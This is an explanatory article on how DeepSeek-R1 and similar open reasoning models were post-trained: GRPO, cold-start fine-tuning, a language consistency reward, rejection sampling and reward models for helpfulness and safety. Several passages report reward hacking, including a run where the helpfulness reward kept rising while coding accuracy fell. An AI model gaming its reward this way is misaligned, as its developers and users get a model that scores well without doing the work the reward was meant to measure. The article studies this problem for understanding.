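# General alignment stages after reasoning reinforcement learning in open models

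## What is missing from a model trained only to reason?

A general alignment stage is a part of a language model's training that teaches it to write readable prose, follow instructions, give answers users like and refuse harmful requests. Other stages train the model to solve harder problems. The distinction matters most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words long, before they answer. Several companies release reasoning models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Examples include DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

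*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss to reinforcement learning, and that of Phi-4-reasoning to curated examples of worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works very well for mathematics and code, but it leaves a gap that is easiest to see in a model whose base received no other training.

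### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer has a neural network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network underneath DeepSeek-R1, was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text.

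The later stages of training are collectively called post-training. Lambert's (2026) textbook on them, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B starts correctly with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

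Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on examples the developer has chosen, each a question followed by the answer the model should give. The model learns to reproduce these examples and picks up the format of a conversation. Someone has to produce the examples, and the model will also copy any faults in them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses, without example answers. Something outside the model gives each response a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to score responses as people would. Lambert associates this kind of training mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test, such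 as a program that compares the model's final number with a reference answer or runs its code against test cases. "Reasoning RL" below means RL on mathematics, code and similar problems with verifiable rewards.

### How GRPO turns right answers into training

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the RL algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G responses. A rule scores them, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

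A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If a model gives four responses to a mathematics question and only the first and fourth reach the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is also 0.5 because each reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

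Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. In DeepSeek's groups of 16, a single correct response gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

For the update itself, let ρ be the probability of a response under the model's current parameters, divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. GRPO maximises the group's average of

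min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

where D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and ε and β are settings that the developer picks. Training therefore pushes ρ up where the advantage is positive and down where it is negative, and the clip removes any benefit from pushing further once ρ has moved by more than ε. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), relies on a second network to estimate how well a response ought to do, usually a network of about the same size as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead and saves the cost.

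In the mathematics part of the training set, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Suppose that one of the two correct responses above explains the solution in clear English, while the other switches into Chinese halfway, repeats itself and ends on a bare number. Both have an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces both. The formula doesn't include tone or clarity, so a clear, courteous response with an arithmetic error gets −1. It also gives no credit for declining a dangerous request, and competition mathematics rarely includes such requests.

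DeepSeek also added a format reward, weighted equally with accuracy, for putting the chain of thought between designated tags. This barely changes the argument, because a reward that every response in a group receives equally cancels out when the advantages are calculated. If the format reward is one point and all four responses have the tags, the rewards become 2, 1, 1, 2 and the advantages stay the same.

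The drift penalty ties the model to an earlier version of itself, but it could do little to preserve an assistant's manners in the run discussed below. The first reference copy was a base model, which had no such manners to preserve. The constraint was also weak, because DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps.

Rewarding good style would require a reward model. A reward model can score nearly anything, but a model trained against it for a long time tends to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers had seen this reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and they deliberately kept reward models out of reasoning RL. A rule that checks the final answer is hard to fool, but it covers only that answer. It doesn't cover all of mathematics either, and the team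 left proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero alongside R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reasoning RL. It skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would discover. The only guidance on format was a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer.

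Training improved R1-Zero's reasoning. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number that a program can check. R1-Zero's score, averaged over many attempts at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. Taking a majority vote among attempts raised it to 86.7%. Nobody taught the model to check its work, yet its chains of thought grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "however" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start.

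*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought. The paper attributes the mixing to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-domain question answering, because its training had covered only reasoning tasks.

Some of this shows up in benchmark scores. Besides AIME, four tests will recur throughout:

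- IFEval measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions that a program can check. One prompt asks for a summary in XML format with fewer than four sentences.
- AlpacaEval 2.0 measures appeal on open-ended requests, most of them fairly easy. A language model acting as judge picks the better of two responses, and the score is a win rate with a correction for length.
- Arena-Hard also uses a language model as judge, on harder prompts that real users submitted to the comparison site Chatbot Arena, with an emphasis on coding and mathematics.
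- GPQA measures scientific reasoning with graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek reports the subset called Diamond.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good comparison. It comes from the same base model, but DeepSeek gave it conventional post-training, with SFT followed by RL. These are the developer's own measurements:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
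|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 85.5 | 53.6 |

Reasoning RL without instruction training appears to have lowered the model's IFEval score by 12 points from DeepSeek-V3-Base's 58.6. The drop is somewhat uncertain because base models' scores depend heavily on how the prompt is worded, and the paper does not specify whether both models got the same wording.

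Two coding results fit the same pattern. R1-Zero beat V3 at competition programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1444 against 1134. But it solved only 12.2% of the tasks on Aider-Polyglot, which required program changes in a prescribed "diff" format, while V3 solved 49.6%. General weakness at practical software work is a poor explanation, since the two models scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports (43.2 against 42.0). Quite possibly, R1-Zero could often write the code but failed to deliver it in the requested format, though these scores aren't enough to confirm that.

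R1-Zero's AlpacaEval score may partly reflect how the model presents its answers. To stop the judge from favouring long responses, DeepSeek showed it only the final summary that follows the chain of thought. When the team later collected R1-Zero's solutions to reasoning problems for reuse, it found that the summaries contained only the final answer. If R1-Zero was as terse on AlpacaEval's everyday requests, the judge was comparing a bare answer with a full reply. This would still be a real fault, since a user who skips the chain of thought would see the same bare answer, but it would be much shallower than an inability to write.

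R1-Zero scored 30.3 on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, compared with 24.9 for V3 and 20.1 for the base model, so its weakness at question answering does not mean that it had forgotten facts. It seems to have mostly lacked the ability to turn what it could work out or recall into a response that suits the person asking.

DeepSeek describes language mixing and poor readability in R1-Zero but doesn't measure either. DeepSeek's safety tests cover V3 and the finished R1 but not R1-Zero. Reasoning RL doesn't train a model to refuse, because of how the reward works, but the results don't show how R1-Zero responds to dangerous requests.

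### How developers fill the gap

Developers have five main remedies. DeepSeek-R1 used four of them, which suggests that it is hard to tell which remedy fixed which problem. Its final RL run appears twice in the table below because the preference rewards came at the end of training and also shared the run with reasoning problems. The fifth remedy, distillation, trains one model on the output of another. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from the same roughly 800,000 examples as R1's second round of SFT, so they had readable reasoning and general material to copy from the start. DeepSeek tested them only on mathematics, science and code, so the scores don't show how much of R1's style they picked up.

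| Remedy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on cleaned reasoning | Rewrites chains of thought into readable form and trains on them before reasoning RL | DeepSeek-R1, with thousands of reworked R1-Zero solutions |
| SFT on general data | Adds examples of writing, factual answers, translation and the like | DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 non-reasoning examples |
| Closing preference stage | Brings in reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness at the end | DeepSeek-R1, in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL run |
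| Joint training | Rewards correct reasoning and preferred responses within one run | DeepSeek-R1, in those same 400 steps |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model on a finished model's responses | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with SFT alone and no RL |

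## How did DeepSeek make R1's reasoning readable?

DeepSeek worked on the readability of R1's chain of thought in two stages. In the first, which it calls the cold start, it fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand R1-Zero solutions that annotators and another model had tidied up. Then, during reasoning RL, it added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek published test scores for the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken after the cold start, R1-Dev1, and after reasoning RL, R1-Dev2.

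### The cold start

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, so DeepSeek used its solutions as raw material and changed how they were written. The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 1.0, high enough to get varied solutions.
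2. It threw out solutions with wrong final answers, using the symbolic mathematics library sympy to compare expressions. It also threw out text that repeated itself or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some chains of thought in a natural, conversational style.
4. With these rewrites as examples, DeepSeek-V3 reworked the others. Its instructions included translating the chain of thought into the language of the question.
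5. V3 also wrote a clean solution to follow each chain of thought, in place of R1-Zero's bare final answer. The prompt told V3 to show the key steps, add no new reasoning and not try to solve the problem itself.
6. Human annotators checked the results.

DeepSeek had already filtered out chains of thought with mixed languages when it asked V3 to translate. Presumably the filter missed some, or some chains were entirely in a different language from the question.

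The original test cases for the 5,151 Codeforces and 2,504 AtCoder programming problems weren't public, so DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate tests. DeepSeek dropped tests that correct submissions failed and favoured those that exposed errors in faulty submissions. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote short responses itself, modelled on examples with only a few sentences of reasoning.

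DeepSeek says it made R1's reasoning readable mainly to improve the product. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while the cold-start examples use "I". These examples first interpret the problem, then reason in detail and check the result. DeepSeek believes users find this more intuitive and engaging. It also concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow, so the rewriting could have removed something useful.

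DeepSeek also warns that the style may lead to unwarranted trust, since the vivid patterns mostly reflect DeepSeek's engineering and don't show that the model has human-like intelligence. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. R1 is asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. In its chain of thought, R1 remarks "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", then reaches the right answer of 3 and rechecks the same assumption several times. A user could easily take the remark as a report of real uncertainty. Marjanović and colleagues doubt that such phrases track R1's uncertainty, because it keeps re-examining points on which it has just expressed confidence. They also caution that data curation and SFT may account for much of what looks human in its reasoning.

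### The language consistency reward

A cold start only sets the starting point for RL. If chains of thought that mix languages reach the right answer more often, GRPO will reinforce the mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, saw this in successive checkpoints of Tina, a small reasoning model. Mixing increased during RL, and mixed-language responses did better than single-language responses to the same question.

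DeepSeek's countermeasure was a simple proportion:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If a 200-word chain of thought on an English question has 150 English words and 50 Chinese ones, its language consistency score is 150/200 = 0.75. DeepSeek adds this score directly to the rest of the reward, so perfect consistency counts as much as a correct answer.

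In the earlier group of four responses, only the first and fourth are correct, and the fourth switches into Chinese halfway. Under the accuracy reward alone, both correct responses had an advantage of +1. If the two wrong responses are entirely in English, the rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1.5, and the advantages become about +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. Training still reinforces the mixed-language response, but only a fifth as strongly as the correct response written entirely in English.

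The language reward also matters when every answer in a group is wrong. Accuracy then doesn't affect the advantages, so the responses with the purest language get positive ones. Even small differences in language can produce large advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the language rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the last response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. These updates reinforce wrong answers for their consistent English, which is one way the reward could reduce accuracy.

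DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward by running RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Language consistency held steady throughout the run with the reward but steadily got worse without it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable output.

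This comparison is the clearest evidence on readability in the R1 paper, because the two runs started from the same model and differed in one reward. It also suggests that the cold start wasn't enough on its own, since DeepSeek says the 7B model had the same cold-start data as R1 and its consistency still declined. The main reservation is that R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many, and the loss of accuracy could be quite different at that size.

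Independent measurements of the full-size models are harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues gave several models 500 mathematics problems in both English and Chinese. Neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched languages on the English versions. On the Chinese versions, R1-Zero switched in 10.9% of problems and R1 in 27.1%, even though only R1 was trained with the language reward.

Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, may explain this. DeepSeek avoids it in its own tests because it makes long reasoning more repetitive. But only 0.38% of R1's tokens on the Chinese problems were in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's, so R1 switched more often but for much shorter stretches. DeepSeek's reward counts words, not switches, so ten isolated English terms in a 2,000-word Chinese chain of thought lower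 it by only half a percent. R1 may therefore have become more consistent by this measure while still using occasional English words.

### From R1-Zero to Dev1 and Dev2

DeepSeek's checkpoint scores look like a simple before-and-after comparison. CNMO is the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, and the Codeforces row gives ratings rather than percentages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 (after cold start) | R1-Dev2 (after reasoning RL) |
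|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 |

DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on the small set of cleaned solutions, for two or three passes through the data. R1-Zero started from the same base but was trained by a long RL run. Dev1 scores 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval and 19 points lower on AIME, but because Dev1 wasn't trained from R1-Zero, these differences don't show the effect of cleaning up R1-Zero itself.

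The base model is therefore a better baseline than R1-Zero for judging the cold start. Training on a few thousand examples raised its AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0%, a large gain even though Dev1 looks weak next to R1-Zero. On IFEval, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero. Roughly half of that gap arose because Dev1 improved on the base model's 58.6, and the other half because R1-Zero fell below it.

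DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set. That's plausible, but the checkpoint scores don't separate the effect of the set's size from the effects of the rewriting. Dev1 also wasn't weaker on every reasoning task, since it beat R1-Zero on Codeforces.

The gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may come in large part from V3's clean solutions, since the judge is given only the text after the chain of thought. A model that has learned to explain its answer could score much higher on these benchmarks even if its chain of thought were no more readable.

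Dev1 and Dev2 are the same model before and after reasoning RL. The training added 15 points on AIME and 16 on CNMO. The IFEval score barely changed, while AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning RL greatly improves reasoning but has a limited effect on tests of user preference.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because R1-Zero's apparent decline on IFEval during reasoning RL didn't recur with Dev1. The reason is uncertain without a controlled run, but two differences stand out. Dev1 already had a workable response format to preserve, and its RL run included the language reward.

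Dev2 still trailed R1-Zero by 4 points on AIME and 14 on CNMO. Making the reasoning readable may have caused some of this gap, but R1-Zero also had far more training. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, not counting the creation of SFT data. The scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

They also don't measure whether Dev2's reasoning was readable. The mathematics tests check only final answers, and the judges never see the chain of thought. The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's next step, sampling solutions from the model after this RL stage to build a larger fine-tuning set. DeepSeek found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and filtered out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. A good deal of the original problem therefore remained after the cold start and the language reward.

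### Questions in a third language

DeepSeek acknowledges that the finished R1 may reason and even respond in English when asked something in a language other than English or Chinese. All of DeepSeek's RL questions were in those two languages, so the language reward never trained R1 to reason in any other.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that R1 reasoned in English even when they told it to think in French. They tested its distilled versions more thoroughly, on 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. When they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B AIME questions in French and told it to think in French, about 97% of its reasoning was in English. When they did the same in Japanese, 80% was in Chinese.

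In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested R1, its distilled versions and several other reasoning models, and found that they mostly answered in the user's language even when their reasoning mixed languages. Mixing was most common for prompts in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with task difficulty. A French speaker may therefore be able to read the answer but not check the reasoning behind it.

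### What does it cost to force the language?

Qi and colleagues forced the issue by starting the chain of thought for the model, with a sentence in the user's language announcing that it would think in that language. For the 32B distilled model, this had the following effect, averaged over the 11 languages:

| Test | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
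| GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The model lost a third of its correct answers on AIME and none on grade-school mathematics, where it already used the requested language most of the time. Accuracy seems to drop on hard problems, where a user would most want to check the reasoning.

One explanation is that mixing languages helps a model think. Li and colleagues argue this from experiments on QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. When they blocked English words in its responses to Chinese mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. They point out that switching languages can be more precise or use fewer tokens. For example, "undefined" is a single token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank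 problems from China's college entrance examination. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself hurt performance, whatever the language.

The results of Wang and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that models reason best in their strongest languages. They restricted the scripts that distilled R1 models could use when reasoning about logic puzzles. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the models had to reason in the question's own script. It improved substantially when they had to use Latin or Chinese characters, with a relative gain of at least 44% for Hindi questions when the reasoning was in Latin script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them, which is hard to explain if mixing languages itself improves reasoning.

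I find the simpler explanation more convincing for most of the loss, though some mixtures do seem useful. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* 

A 2025 study compared three ways of writing the reasoning for Korean questions. Korean-only reasoning clearly lowered accuracy. English reasoning that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean beat both Korean-only and English-only reasoning in most cases.

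Training a model to reason in the user's language should reduce accuracy less than forcing it to do so at inference time, and the evidence mostly supports this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B distilled model on as few as 100 examples per language. It then reasoned in Japanese, Thai or Telugu much more consistently, but its accuracy still fell.

The French company Mistral rewarded its model for keeping to one language from the start of RL. As *Magistral* (2025) describes, it translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, chain of thought and answer were in the same language. Mistral reports that the model then followed the user's language closely, with little switching and no loss of reasoning performance. *LANG* (2026) uses a stricter rule that gives a response a reward of 1 only if its language, format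 and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise.

These rules treat the same response very differently. The table leaves out points for format and assumes the language classifier detects the switch into Chinese.

| Response to an English question | DeepSeek | Magistral | LANG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in English | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Correct, half in Chinese | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong, all in English | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

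Mistral's bonus does little more than favor correct answers in consistent language over other correct answers. LANG's rule gives a correct answer in mixed languages no more credit than a wrong one, but it never rewards a wrong answer for consistent language, which DeepSeek's reward can do.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tested rewards for reasoning in the prompt's language on a larger scale. For languages the models had seen in training, 94.9% of responses used the right one. Reasoning in English was still more accurate, but the gap was smaller than in earlier work that hadn't trained models at length to reason in other languages. When prompted in a new language, models trained in only one language used the prompt's language for just 35% of their reasoning and their training language for 51%. Models trained in several languages consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, even when it was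 new to them. R1's tendency to revert to English may therefore have been fairly easy to fix by including more than two languages among the RL questions.

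## What did R1's second fine-tuning and final RL stage change?

Reasoning RL left Dev2 strong at mathematics and code, but its output was still sometimes hard to read and its AlpacaEval score was 14 points below DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek addressed both problems in two more stages. It first used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by Dev2, for a second round of SFT, which produced a checkpoint called Dev3. It then trained Dev3 with RL, at first on reasoning problems and later on everyday requests as well, and released the result as R1.

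### Turning Dev2's solutions into training data

DeepSeek produced the reasoning examples by rejection sampling, generating several responses to each question and keeping only those that passed a check. Suppose Dev2 answers a geometry problem eight times and gets it right three times, but one correct response switches into Chinese and another is a single very long paragraph. DeepSeek would discard those two and the five wrong answers, and keep the remaining one. This process yielded about 600,000 examples.

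This filter treats mixed languages much more strictly than the language reward did. During reasoning RL, a correct response written half in Chinese still received three quarters of the maximum reward, whereas here it is excluded from the training set. But the new model is trained only on Dev2's successes, so a problem that Dev2 never solved contributes nothing. A response that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning can also pass if the filter checks only the answer.

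Reasoning RL had used only problems that a rule could grade. For the SFT set, DeepSeek added questions that DeepSeek-V3 graded by comparing each response with a reference answer. V3 acted as a generative reward model, writing an analysis before labelling the response correct or incorrect. Its instructions reserved "correct" for responses that matched the reference in both reasoning and conclusion. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, names rules and comparison against a known answer as the two kinds of reward that resisted reward hacking well. It adds that the comparison works best for answers of a phrase or a sentence and generalises poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

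The remaining 200,000 or so examples covered writing, role-play, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself, and software engineering tasks such as program repair and web development. DeepSeek took some directly from V3's SFT data. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number and average length of the examples in each domain, and the last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
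|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General material makes up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because a worked solution to a competition problem is so much longer than a poem or a translation. SFT trains a model to predict tokens, so unless DeepSeek weighted the examples to compensate, everyday requests had a far smaller part in this stage than the headline ratio of 600,000 to 200,000 suggests. (The general row falls short of 200,000 probably because some of the software engineering examples are in the code row.)

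Nearly all the examples consist of one question and one response. DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations and leaves collecting multi-turn data for later.

### Reasoning about everyday requests

V3 is a conventional model, so the examples of good writing or translation in its existing data go straight to the answer. A reasoning model also needs examples of how to think about such requests. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering. It left the chain of thought out for simple messages such as "hello", so R1 would also see cases that need no deliberation.

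DeepSeek set rules for the style of this thinking text:

- Paragraphs should be short, so that the ideas are easy to follow.
- The tone should be conversational, without technical formatting such as markdown.
- The thinking should start with the user. The model should consider who is asking, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they haven't stated.

DeepSeek describes the last rule as the most important. Human annotators then checked the accuracy of the results.

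One published example is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". In its chain of thought, the model reasons that such an ending calls for a surprise and settles on an underwater treasure hunt. It considers two rhyme schemes and plans four-line stanzas, the first to set the scene and the second to reveal the tentacles. The poem follows this plan.

DeepSeek reports that these artificial chains of thought made the model interpret requests more precisely, because they bring out format constraints and clarify what the user wants. This mechanism is plausible, since a model that has just written that a poem must end on a certain phrase can refer back to that constraint when it starts the last line. But DeepSeek published no run without these chains of thought, so their contribution is unknown. V3 wrote the thinking about poems because a prompt asked for it, whereas RL had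 shaped Dev2's reasoning in the mathematics examples according to whether it led to right answers.

### A new model trained on the old one's output

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek fine-tuned Dev2 or DeepSeek-V3-Base on this data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says the second SFT continues from the RL checkpoint, "restoring general-purpose capabilities". *VERIRL* (2025), a paper about training models to write code for hardware design, says DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base instead. Marjanović and colleagues call the stage a "re-start".

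DeepSeek restarted from the base model for the second SFT. The hyperparameter section of *DeepSeek-R1* gives DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point for both the cold start and the second SFT, with two or three passes through the data each time. The first version of the paper also describes retraining the base model at this stage.

Dev3 therefore inherited none of Dev2's parameters. The cold start and reasoning RL influenced it only through about 600,000 filtered responses used as training data. Dev3 is best understood as another distilled model, with Dev2 as the main teacher and a fresh copy of Dev2's base model as the student.

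Dev3 restarted from the base model, so it never acquired Dev2's habit of mixing languages, except to the extent that the base model already had it or the filter let examples through. "Repair" is therefore a misleading word for this process. When a developer repairs a model by further training, the model has to unlearn a habit, which may return in situations that the new training didn't cover. The restart also risked losing abilities, because Dev3 had no way to learn any that Dev2 had but didn't display in its 600,000 surviving responses.

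Comparing Dev2's scores with Dev3's therefore means comparing two models trained separately from the same base, one with a small SFT stage and a long RL run and the other with a large SFT stage alone. The difference doesn't measure the effect of general data on a model that has already been through reasoning RL. The final RL stage did start from Dev3 and update its parameters, so a before-and-after comparison is justified there.

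### What the final stage rewards

For the final RL stage, DeepSeek combined the rewards it already had with two reward models:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward comes from rules, as in R1-Zero's training. The general reward is a reward model's score plus a reward for the correct format. The language reward is the same one used in reasoning RL. The rewards that apply depend on the prompt. For a mathematics problem, rules check the response against a reference answer, without a reward model. A request for a cover letter has no reference answer, so a reward model scores the response.

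Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for each.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses in which DeepSeek-V3 had picked the better one. V3 was told to write its own answer to the prompt first, then compare the two responses with it and correct any mistakes. It also had to judge whether they were helpful, relevant and concise, consider creativity where appropriate, and look for missing information. It then chose one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times with the order shuffled and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long answers. The preferences in this data are V3's, although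 DeepSeek describes aligning R1 with human preferences.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The model learned to classify responses individually instead of ranking pairs. This suits safety training because ranking could teach a model that the milder of two dangerous answers is good.

The two reward models also get different parts of the response. DeepSeek gives the helpfulness model only the final answer, so that the score reflects usefulness to the user and interferes as little as possible with the reasoning. A good chain of thought often contains false starts and repeated checks. If the helpfulness model scored these too, it might give the response a lower score, and training would then push R1 towards reasoning that looks tidy but possibly has fewer of the checks that catch errors.

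The safety model receives the chain of thought as well as the final answer, because harmful content can appear in either. A model might work out how to make a poison in its chain of thought and then refuse to give the recipe. The final answer would look safe, but R1 shows its chain of thought, so the user would still have the recipe.

The helpfulness model doesn't receive the chain of thought, but its scores still affect it. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so when an answer scores well, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Hiding the chain of thought prevents the helpfulness model from directly rewarding reasoning written to score well, but it also means that the helpfulness reward doesn't favor readable reasoning. The language reward is the only one in this stage that directly targets readability, and it measures only the choice of language.

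### Why DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps

The final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek trained only on reasoning problems for the first 1,300, then introduced the general prompts and the preference rewards for the last 400. It lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 in this stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

The last 400 steps provided very little preference training. If each step used 32 questions, as DeepSeek reports for its other RL runs, those steps covered 12,800 questions. DeepSeek had assembled about 66,000 general prompts, so R1 would have seen fewer than a fifth of them in those steps, even if none of the questions were mathematical.

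DeepSeek kept the period short because of reward hacking. It describes a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The published plot covers about 700 steps, with a reward axis from 3 to 5 and a pass rate axis from 0.28 to 0.36. The pass rate therefore fell by at most about eight percentage points, though a drop that large would be more than a fifth of the problems the model had been able to solve.

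Part of the danger is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, so small differences in reward model scores can count as much as large ones. Suppose four responses to a request get reward model scores of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 4.4, and the same scores for format and language. Their advantages are about −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. If the responses were instead nearly equal in quality, with scores of 3.50, 3.52, 3.54 and 3.64, the advantages would be exactly the same. Training would reinforce the last response just as strongly, even though the smaller differences may only reflect noise or a slight bias in the reward model toward bullet points.

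Rule-based rewards are less exposed to this because correct answers to a mathematics problem all get the same score. A reward model almost never scores two responses equally, so nearly every group has a single highest-scoring response. If the reward model has a consistent bias, the policy will learn to exploit it over hundreds of training steps.

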